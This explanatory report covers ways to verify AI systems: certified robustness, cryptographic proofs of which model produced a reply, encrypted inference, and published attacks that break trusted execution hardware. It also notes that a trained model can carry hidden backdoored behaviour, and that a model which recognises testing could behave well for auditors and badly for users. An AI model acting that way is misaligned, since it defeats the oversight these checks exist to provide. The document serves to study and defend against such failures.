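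In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out exactly how far an attacker has to go. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, the label cannot change within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

A normally distributed value has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Suppose σ is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". If p were below 0.993, the chance of all 1,000 getting that label would be less than one in a thousand, so the user can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, which makes R about 0.61. With 100,000 copies, all labelled "cat", R would rise only to 0.95.

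R is the straight-line distance between two pictures. If R is limited to 0.61, an attacker could change a single number by 0.61, or change all 150,528 numbers in a VGG16 picture equally, each by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

The method works for networks of any size because it only needs to run them. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper about the classifiers that screen language models for harmful content, notes that the method scales to large transformers but requires retraining the classifier on noisy inputs. Users also have to run the network a thousand times instead of once, and the guarantee covers only the majority vote of those runs.

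### Language models

Robustness is harder to define for text than for images because text has no natural equivalent of slightly brightening a pixel. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one letter, while two sentences with the same meaning may have no words in common. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a full formal definition of robustness for text as an open problem. It also reports that solvers and methods like interval bounds so far apply only to small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

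One workaround is to convert sentences into points in space. For safeNLP, another of the 2026 benchmarks, researchers took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot and generated variants with typing errors, changed words or different phrasing. A language model turned each variant into a point with 30 coordinates. The researchers drew the smallest box around the variants of each question, and the tools had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A chatbot could use such a classifier to make sure it tells users who ask that it is a machine.

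The proof covers infinitely many points, but the classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and nobody has verified the much larger model that produces the 30 numbers. The proof doesn't apply if a user's phrasing lands outside the box.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues a different guarantee, a rigorous limit on how often a model gives an unsafe answer. The simplest such limit comes from sampling. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no unsafe answers, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of unsafe answers is below one in a thousand for prompts chosen the same way. This limit doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose their prompts at random. It would also allow up to a million unsafe answers a day at a company with a billion daily conversations.

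Researchers have proved more about very small transformers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of models trained to find the largest of K numbers. The proofs use mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. Running a model on every input would also prove its accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million inputs for K = 4 and about 10³⁶ for K = 20. A proof based on how the model works can cover many inputs at once.

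The team tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that explanations match the weights only approximately, and the leftover errors can have no pattern. A short proof then has to use the worst case for each error, and these worst cases add up, as they did with intervals.

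The Dafny function Largest solves the same problem in a few lines, and its proof shows that it is correct for lists of every length. Even for a task this simple, verifying a program is much easier than verifying a network that has learned the task.

### Extracting what a network has learned

Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people should generally not deploy powerful neural networks. They argue that networks are good at learning because training can improve their weights in many small steps, but that this advantage disappears once training ends. People could then turn what the network has learned into ordinary code, verify the code and run that instead. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little or no loss of speed.

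In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compares this to a scientist who discovers how to fly a rocket to a space station. People would ask for the method as a program and check it, rather than put the scientist at the controls.

Ordinary code would also be easier than a neural network to combine with other proofs. Daggitt (2026), in slides on verifying software that contains neural networks, warns that just writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the assistant, because even small networks have tens of millions of parameters.

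So far, researchers have extracted only simple algorithms from neural networks. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called MIPS, which trains the smallest network it can find for a task, simplifies the weights and then looks for a pattern in the network's internal states. For example, if one internal value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5. The system can then rewrite the values as 1.5 × k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5, which shows that the network is storing a whole number. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which represented the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. MIPS then searches for the shortest formulas that connect these numbers and writes them out in Python.

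MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks on short lists of numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The researchers had already dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. "Correct" means that the program made no mistakes in testing, and proving it correct would be a further step.

MIPS works on recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. Transformers, the basis of today's language models, tend to store many features in overlapping groups of neurons, which makes formulas hard to recover. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by designing a transformer in which some parts can only copy a number from one position to another and others can only do arithmetic on a couple of numbers at a time. Their method did about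 as well as MIPS on the tasks that both attempted. But this doesn't show that anyone could extract a program from an ordinary transformer, let alone a large language model.

Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with the network's intelligence. He points out that cats can't write down anything they know, while people can turn a modest part of their knowledge into code. The conjecture is plausible but untested. Tegmark and Omohundro raise the concern that a system may need at least human-level general intelligence before it can put all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late. They therefore also suggest having a second AI system study the first one's weights.

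Some knowledge may have no compact form. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for recognising objects in photographs, and learned networks easily outperformed those rules. A program extracted from such a network might be as long as the network and just as hard to specify. When the goal is easy to state, as with the rocket, an AI system can often write the verified code directly instead of extracting it from a network. Agents already do this for cryptographic software.

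Cryptographic theory indicates that, under standard hardness assumptions, someone who trains a model can sometimes hide behaviour in it that no feasible inspection would reveal. If the owner runs a verified program instead, any hidden behaviour carried over from the network would still have to meet the specification, a guarantee that no inspection of the network can provide.

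## How can cryptography show which code or model ran?

A verified program protects people only if it is the program their computers run. Software distributors have dealt with this problem for decades, mainly with signatures, reproducible builds and public logs.

### Signed releases, reproducible builds and public logs

A software company signs the hash of each release, and a customer's computer checks the signature before installing an update. The check detects changes made to the file after signing, but not changes made before. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and planted a back door in its updates. SolarWinds then signed the updates, so the signatures were valid, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

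A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Most builds don't start out reproducible, because build tools add details such as the time and folder names. Once developers have removed these differences, anyone can compile the public source code and compare the resulting file's hash with the official one. The hashes would differ if one infected build machine had inserted a back door, but they would match if the back door were in the source code, because everyone who compiled it would get the same infected file.

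A thief with the company's signing key could still send a doctored release to a single victim without anyone else seeing it. Some distributors therefore record the hash of every release in a public log that permits only additions, and customers' computers refuse any release that is missing from it. The log's operator arranges the hashes in a *Merkle tree*, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single value, the root, is left. To prove that a release is one of about a million entries (2²⁰), the operator supplies 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The customer's computer combines them with the release's hash and checks that the result equals the root. The thief now has to record the doctored release's hash in the public log, where the company can notice it if it monitors the log.

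None of this shows that a program is harmless. A publisher can sign malware, build it reproducibly and log it.

### Tying an answer to a set of weights

People who download a model can check its hash, as they can with any other file. Users of a hosted model can't do this because they receive only the text it generates. The provider could quietly serve a smaller model than the one it advertises, or one with more coarsely rounded weights, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

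Running a trained model is called inference, and a proof of inference works like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. A client sends a prompt and receives a reply.
3. The provider produces a proof that weights matching the commitment turn this prompt into this reply.
4. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

If the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can check the output by rerunning the prompt, so a proof only saves them that computation. If the weights are secret, the provider needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the client without revealing anything about the weights. Roughly, the provider masks the numbers it discloses with fresh random values, much as a one-time pad masks a message. The client can confirm that the masked numbers satisfy the right equations, but the numbers would look equally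 random whatever the weights were.

According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, clients also need to get the commitment from someone they trust. Otherwise, a provider could commit to a cheap model, sell it as an expensive one, and still produce a valid proof for every reply.

### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product. Suppose someone claims that AB = C, where (writing each row in its own brackets)

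A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]

The last entry should be 50. To test the claim, the checker picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr.

- With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51). The checker has caught the error.
- With r = (1, 0), Br is (5, 7), and A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43). The checker has missed it, because this r ignores the second column.

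A wrong product of any size escapes at most half the time. Let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry d in row i and column j. Row i of Dr equals d × rⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the choices rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1 can make the total zero. After k rounds with independent random vectors,

Pr[every round misses the error] ≤ 2⁻ᵏ

Twenty rounds bring the chance of accepting a wrong product below one in a million. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices in the usual way takes 10¹² multiplications, while each round of the test needs only about 3 × 10⁸ steps, so twenty rounds take about 1/170 of the work of redoing the multiplication. But the checker must choose the random vector r after receiving the claimed product C. With 2 × 2 matrices, for example, someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any errors in the second column of C,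 and the test would miss them.

### From one product to a whole network

Freivalds' test requires the checker to have all three matrices, but the client of a hosted model doesn't have the weights. *Succinct* proofs, which are short and quick to check compared with the computation, avoid this problem by using commitments that the provider can open at a few random points. Most recent systems for large models combine these commitments with a method called sumcheck.

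The top left entry of C is 19 because 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. Describe the first row of A by a(x) = 1 + x and the first column of B by b(x) = 5 + 2x, so that x = 0 gives 1 and 5, and x = 1 gives 2 and 7. The provider has committed to both. To prove that a(0)b(0) + a(1)b(1) = 19:

1. The provider sends the product of the two formulas, s(x) = 5 + 7x + 2x².
2. The client checks that s(0) + s(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
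3. The client picks a random number, say 3, and the provider opens the commitments there to show that a(3) = 4 and b(3) = 11.
4. The client checks that s(3) = 44 = 4 × 11.

A provider who claimed 20 would need a different formula, such as 5 + 8x + 2x², which passes the check in step 2. But two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, and this one gives 47 at x = 3. If the client chooses x from two billion numbers, a false claim passes about one time in a billion. For longer sums, each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The client still needs only one value from each list at the end.

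The proof works backwards from the model's output. It reduces a claim about each layer's output to claims about that layer's weights and its input, which is the previous layer's output, until the only remaining claims are about the prompt and the committed weights.

Functions such as the exponentials inside a language model are hard to express with sums and products. Xia and colleagues explain that the provider instead commits to a table of every valid input-output pair, then proves that each pair it used is in the table. For ReLU on 8-bit numbers, the table would have 256 rows, including (−5, 0) and (7, 7).

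The provider can derive the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the client doesn't have to be online to pick them. Hashing stops the provider from choosing numbers that would help it cheat. A cheating provider could still retry many times in private, so each attempt must have a tiny chance of success. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), that chance is about 2⁻¹⁰³, so even 2⁶⁰ attempts would have only about a 2⁻⁴³ chance of producing a success.

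Proof systems are programs, so they can have bugs. Runtime Verification, which has used Lean to verify parts of two popular proof systems, warns that a bug in one step of the checking procedure can silently invalidate every proof a system produces.

### What proofs of inference cost

A proof covers every intermediate value in the computation, using whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits, whereas AI chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Until recently, this made proofs of large models impractical. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved one run of GPT-2, a model from 2019, in about 22 seconds. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

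On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype developed with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At its average speed, FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove the same number. Solberg's Sable, also from November 2026, proves runs of smaller models with public weights.

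| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 110 tokens a second, in batches of 24 requests | 44 tokens a second, for a text of 4,096 |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB, for a text of 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
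| Time compared with plain inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The overheads in the table use different baselines. Solberg compares Sable with his own software for running the same model. Sable's overhead would be a factor of about 90 against a faster standard program, similar to FlashProve's. At public rental prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. That is cheap for a contested medical or legal answer, but a company with a billion conversations a day could not afford to prove them all.

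Attestable, a start-up, claims a speed of at least 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company has published neither the total proving time nor enough detail for outsiders to check its security claims.

Both published systems have gaps that matter to a client. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard, and it can't distinguish a truncated reply from a complete, shorter one. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices among likely words and the decision to stop, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden for about 16 million requests, after which the provider needs another 39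 minutes to make a new commitment. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

The proof also arrives after the reply (Exame, *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta*, 2026), so a client may act on a doctored answer before the check fails.

### The trouble with rounding

Because of rounding, the result of ordinary inference depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this order often depends on how many requests the server is processing at once. The differences in the result are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two candidates have almost equal scores, and all the later text then builds on that different token.

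A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a slightly different version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 ranks the same next token first as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. FlashProve's version differed from the original on 6.8 per cent of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If differences occurred independently at the lower rate, the two would match on every token of a 100-token reply with probability 0.932¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. This is consistent with Ticong's report that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's version at every token.

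To offer exact proofs, a provider has to serve the whole-number version to its customers. The loss in quality may be acceptable. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) attempts to prove replies from unmodified systems, but the mathematical argument that its fastest version keeps secrets is unfinished, and most of its results are for small models.

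### Cheaper checks

An auditor who has the weights can rerun a random sample of requests. If the auditor reruns 1 per cent of them and the provider cheated on 500, the chance of sampling at least one of those is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. If the provider cheated only once, the chance is 1 per cent. Random checks therefore suit a client who worries about a provider saving money on every reply, but they are nearly useless against an attacker who wants to change a single reply.

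Because of rounding, even an honest rerun gives different numbers. The auditor can accept small differences, but a provider could then hide a version of the model that is slightly cheaper to run within that margin. The alternative is to make inference deterministic, so that the same request always gives exactly the same numbers. *DiFR* notes that engineers can do this on a fixed type of chip with fixed software, but few large services have such a uniform setup. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to do it without rewriting the low-level code. The system generates text as usual, recalculates it in a fixed order, and goes back if the two results disagree. *Vosti* (2026) formally defines deterministic inference and presents a system verified to provide it. The system's speed is comparable to that of ordinary software when most of the work is generating text.

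If inference is deterministic, a client can also send the same request to two providers. If the replies differ, a referee asks each provider for its intermediate result halfway through, then a quarter or three quarters of the way through, and so on until it finds the first step where their results differ. Searching a billion steps takes about 30 questions, and the referee has to recompute only the disputed step. This works as long as one of the two providers is honest.

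*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one provider. The provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to the value of every neuron. The client picks an output neuron at random and checks its value against the committed weights and the neurons that feed into it. The client then picks one of those neurons and repeats the check, continuing until it reaches the input. Checking a whole path takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes. The team first tried checking isolated neurons, but most of those checks passed because a substituted model often differed noticeably only in its later layers.

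In exchange, the check gives a weaker guarantee. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, it caught every substituted model that behaved very differently from the original, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. But the team can only conjecture that no better forgery exists, and the values the check opens reveal information about the model.

*TOPLOC* compresses some of the model's intermediate values into a fingerprint that tolerates rounding. In its developers' tests, it detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. The checker needs the weights, and tests can't rule out a substitution designed to match the fingerprint. Hardware attestation is faster than a cryptographic proof and can keep the weights secret, but the client has to trust the chip's maker.

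### Proofs about training

A provider may also want to prove how it trained the model, for instance that it left out certain data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls this substantially harder than proving inference, because training takes much longer, involves random choices and changes the model at every step.

The method that takes the least computation is to repeat part of the training. The developer commits to the data, its order and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An auditor picks a few stretches between consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training for each, and compares the results. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats 20, using 2 per cent of the original computation. If the developer faked a tenth of the stretches, the auditor would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If the developer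 faked only one, perhaps to add forbidden data, the probability would be 2 per cent. Rounding is also a problem here, because it forces the auditor to tolerate small differences. In 2021 Rui Zhang and colleagues exploited that tolerance to forge a training record with much less computation than training takes.

A cryptographic proof can cover every training step instead. So far, researchers have done this mainly for a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one graphics processor. If the same ratio held for a three-month full training run, proving it on the same hardware would take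 250 years.

Some developers therefore prove less. zkLLMPoT shows that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on examples chosen by an auditor, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model. It takes 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training lasted. ZkAudit starts with a proof that committed weights came from committed data. Auditors can later ask any question about the weights or data that a program can answer, such as whether the data contains a particular book, and receive the answer with a proof.

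The secrecy is incomplete because the proof or the checking program reveals the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this method is often a trade secret. A developer could also poison the data before committing to it. Even a perfect proof of one training run can't rule out further training afterwards, though a client who checks replies against the final commitment would notice the change.

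### Computing on encrypted data

All these methods protect the client from a dishonest answer, but the provider still reads the prompt. Homomorphic encryption lets the provider compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.

The bare form of RSA shows that this is possible. Take a tiny public key that encrypts a number m as m³, with arithmetic that wraps around at 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 3 becomes 27. A server that sees only 8 and 27 can multiply them to get 216, which wraps around to 18. That is also the encryption of 6, since 6³ = 216. The server has multiplied 2 by 3 without learning either number or the answer. (Bare RSA isn't secure, and the padding that makes it secure destroys this property.)

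RSA in this form allows only multiplication. In 2009 Craig Gentry constructed the first *fully* homomorphic scheme, which allows both addition and multiplication and so, in principle, any computation. Like the lattice schemes used in post-quantum cryptography, such schemes hide data by adding small random errors. The errors grow with every operation, and the server must periodically run a computationally intensive procedure to shrink them before they make the data unrecoverable.

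Encryption also makes the data much larger. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for encrypted text generation, packs 32,768 numbers into one encrypted block. With its settings, a full-sized block takes about 29 megabytes, about 440 times as much as the same numbers in ordinary 16-bit form. Encryption increases running time even more than data size. An earlier system, THOR, reportedly took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a 128-token text. The same job takes a few milliseconds without encryption, so encryption made it around 100,000 times slower.

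Researchers now attempt larger models. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model on an encrypted text of 128 tokens using a single graphics processor. Adding processors doesn't always make inference faster. *TurboFHE* (2026) found that plans from another system, Cerium, ran more slowly on a workstation's eight processors than on four because the links between them couldn't carry the data fast enough.

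Encryption doesn't show which model ran, because a server can run the wrong model on encrypted data as easily as on plain text. A client who wants both privacy and assurance that the right model ran also needs a proof, which adds its own overhead. Encryption also prevents the provider from reading requests for help with a crime, which some people will consider a serious drawback.

### What a proof says about a harmful model

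The main objection to these methods is that a correct run of a dangerous model is still dangerous. If a model gives instructions for making a poison, the provider can prove beyond reasonable doubt that the committed weights produced them. A proof of inference doesn't show whether the answer is safe, just as the valid signature on a compromised SolarWinds update didn't show whether the code was safe.

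Someone who has evaluated a model still needs to know that people are using the same one. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and serves customers a biased one. If the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model that auditors test, customers can check later replies against it. Customers should also insist that the proof cover any hidden instructions the provider adds to the prompt, since these can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Even then, a model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well for auditors and badly for everyone else, and the proofs would still be valid.

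*AViD Workshop 2026* points out that such proofs would also benefit AI companies themselves, by helping them detect insiders who tamper with a model in use. For this purpose, a company can commit to all its replies and then prove only one in a thousand, chosen at random. At FlashProve's overhead, this would add 7 to 9 per cent to the cost of inference. If someone had tampered with 1 per cent of a million replies, the chance that all 1,000 proofs missed it would be about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 23,000.

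Governments could use the same method to check that a company serves only approved models. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help in "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast companies develop more capable systems. Such limits would mostly concern training, where proofs take far more computation. A company might also run an undeclared computation on other chips, which no proof about a declared one would reveal, so inspectors would need some way to account for the chips.

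## What can secure hardware add, and how has it been broken?

When a cryptographic proof of every reply would take too much computation, a client can get another kind of evidence from the server's processor with far less. Many server processors can create a *trusted execution environment*, a region meant to stop anyone, even the machine's owner, from reading or changing the code and data inside. In a data centre, the region usually holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cloud company rents to a customer. The company runs its virtual machines with a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read and change everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are designed to prevent this. In both, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives.

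### How attestation works

The customer also needs to know that the right software is running inside the region, so the processor produces an *attestation*, a signed report of the software it has loaded.

| Step | What happens | Whom the client has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The maker puts a secret signing key in the chip and certifies the matching public key | The maker, not to misuse the key or certify a fake chip |
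| Launch | The chip hashes the software as it loads it | The designers of the chip and its built-in software, to have left no way of changing the hash or the loaded software |
| Report | The client sends a random number, and the chip signs the hash together with that number | Anyone with access to the machine, not to have extracted the key |
| Check | The client checks the signature and certificate, then compares the hash with a published value | The publisher of the hash and the people who reviewed the software |

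The random number makes every report different. Without it, a dishonest operator could start the right software once, keep the report and show it to clients while running something else. (Real processors use a chain of several keys, but the principle is the same.)

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations for a fake machine. They might not be able to read data on machines already running, but clients might send new data to the fake one.

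The report describes the software only as it was at launch. If an attacker later exploits a bug in it, the hash stays the same.

### Confidential computing for AI

Language models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protected region has to include them. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, first offered this on its H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor, but not the data in its own memory or on the direct links between several H100s. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those too.

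A developer who runs a model on a cloud company's computers can use attestation to protect the weights. The developer sends the weights encrypted, and a separate server releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation report matches the approved software. If the hardware works as intended, the cloud company can then run the model but not copy it.

Some companies use attestation to support a promise that their staff can't read customers' requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and the phone sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. Outsiders can inspect that software, but users still have to trust Apple because it makes the chips, runs the servers and publishes the software. Meta has a similar system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp.

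The protection does not have to slow a model down much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on one machine with protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four B200 chips and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Training on eight chips was 10 to 13 per cent slower. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they also report that standard software with poor settings loses 30 to 40 per cent of its performance.

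Most of that loss is avoidable. With protection on, each command to the graphics processor takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. A test program that sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, one by one, took 2.4 times as long with protection, but bundling the commands reduced the slowdown to 4 per cent.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger loss on a single H100. Protection reduced the output of a 7-billion-parameter model by 15 per cent, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model by 17 per cent. The first token also took 22 and 28 per cent longer to arrive, respectively.

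A 3 per cent overhead adds 0.3 seconds to a reply that normally takes ten seconds. A cryptographic proof of the same reply would take 12 to 16 minutes at FlashProve's overhead. But the proof remains convincing even if the provider has taken its chips apart, whereas an attestation may not. Both benchmark studies measured only speed and did not test whether the protection worked.

### Attacks through the memory

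A server's main memory sits on removable boards. Someone with physical access can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and one of these memory boards. Researchers published four attacks that use an interposer in 2025 and 2026. The targets included SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Equipment | Effect on memory | What failed |
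|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Records encrypted data | Secrecy on SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Makes different addresses share one location | Secrecy and integrity on SGX; SEV-SNP was also vulnerable |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data on newer memory | Secrecy on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP; Intel's attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Discards new data, so that old data remains | Integrity on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP; secrecy and attestation on TDX |

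The costs of WireTap and Battering RAM come from Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025). In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that earlier work priced such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts, with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the server's software, which a cloud operator already has.

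Recorded encrypted data is useful to an attacker because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address produces the same encrypted text. The attacker can't decrypt the text but can recognise when a value repeats. If a program handles a secret in small pieces, each with only a few possible values, the repetitions can reveal the secret. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

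Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key in this way from an Intel machine with all its security updates. Anyone with that key can sign a report for any software on any computer. The researchers also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as their own and ran AI workloads with no protection. A dishonest provider could do the same and read every prompt while its clients saw valid reports.

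Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. But it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, and Intel dropped the changing encryption to support a terabyte on servers.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of another guarantee, freshness, which ensures that the processor reads the latest data written to memory. Suppose a protected program changes a bank balance from 100 to 20, and an interposer discards the change. The processor later reads 100, and because the value decrypts correctly, it can't tell that the balance is out of date. The researchers used such stale data to take control of the tables that determine which memory a TDX virtual machine may use. They then gave a backdoored virtual machine the launch hash of a legitimate one, and the backdoored machine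 passed attestation.

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), De Meulemeester and colleagues read other customers' memory only in TDX's default mode. The stricter optional mode prevents this, but they could still forge the launch hash in that mode. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that physical attacks were outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it did not plan to list them as vulnerabilities. It recommended the stricter mode against attacks like Battering RAM and advised clients to find out how well the machine's owner guards it. Intel and AMD also called DDRop out of scope, as reported in SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel told Chuang's team that a software update could not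 change the encryption in existing processors, so attacks like TEE.fail will probably remain possible for years.

### Attacks by software alone

Manufacturers can't give the same answer about attacks that require no physical access. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand a hostile hypervisor, but researchers defeated it with software several times in 2026.

In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described how to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. The secret is part of the hardware, so an update can't replace it. The Mior attack, described on the researchers' page *Mior* (2026), causes AMD's security processor to leave important memory protections off. The attacker can then read and change a protected virtual machine or forge its attestation.

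Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the server's start-up software. Skyfall, announced in the same week in November, requires control of only the hypervisor. According to *SKYFALL*, the attack recovers data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache, and AMD gave it an official vulnerability number. The researchers demonstrated both attacks in laboratories, not against working cloud services.

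A client can also check a genuine server and still send data to a different one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work on this problem led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attestation identifies the software but not the machine's location, and an attacker could silently redirect a connection to a compromised machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing.

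### When the adversary owns the machine

Encryption normally keeps the key away from the adversary. Someone who steals an encrypted laptop, for example, does not get the password with it. But a trusted execution environment keeps the key inside a chip that the adversary may own. An adversary who owns the chip can study it unobserved for months and buy more of the same model to practise on.

The owner may also need to break only one chip. Suppose a service accepts attestations from any of 10,000 chips, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking its key. The chance that at least one key leaks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. On the Secret blockchain, every machine that validated transactions held the same master key, so Chuang's team could get it by attacking one machine.

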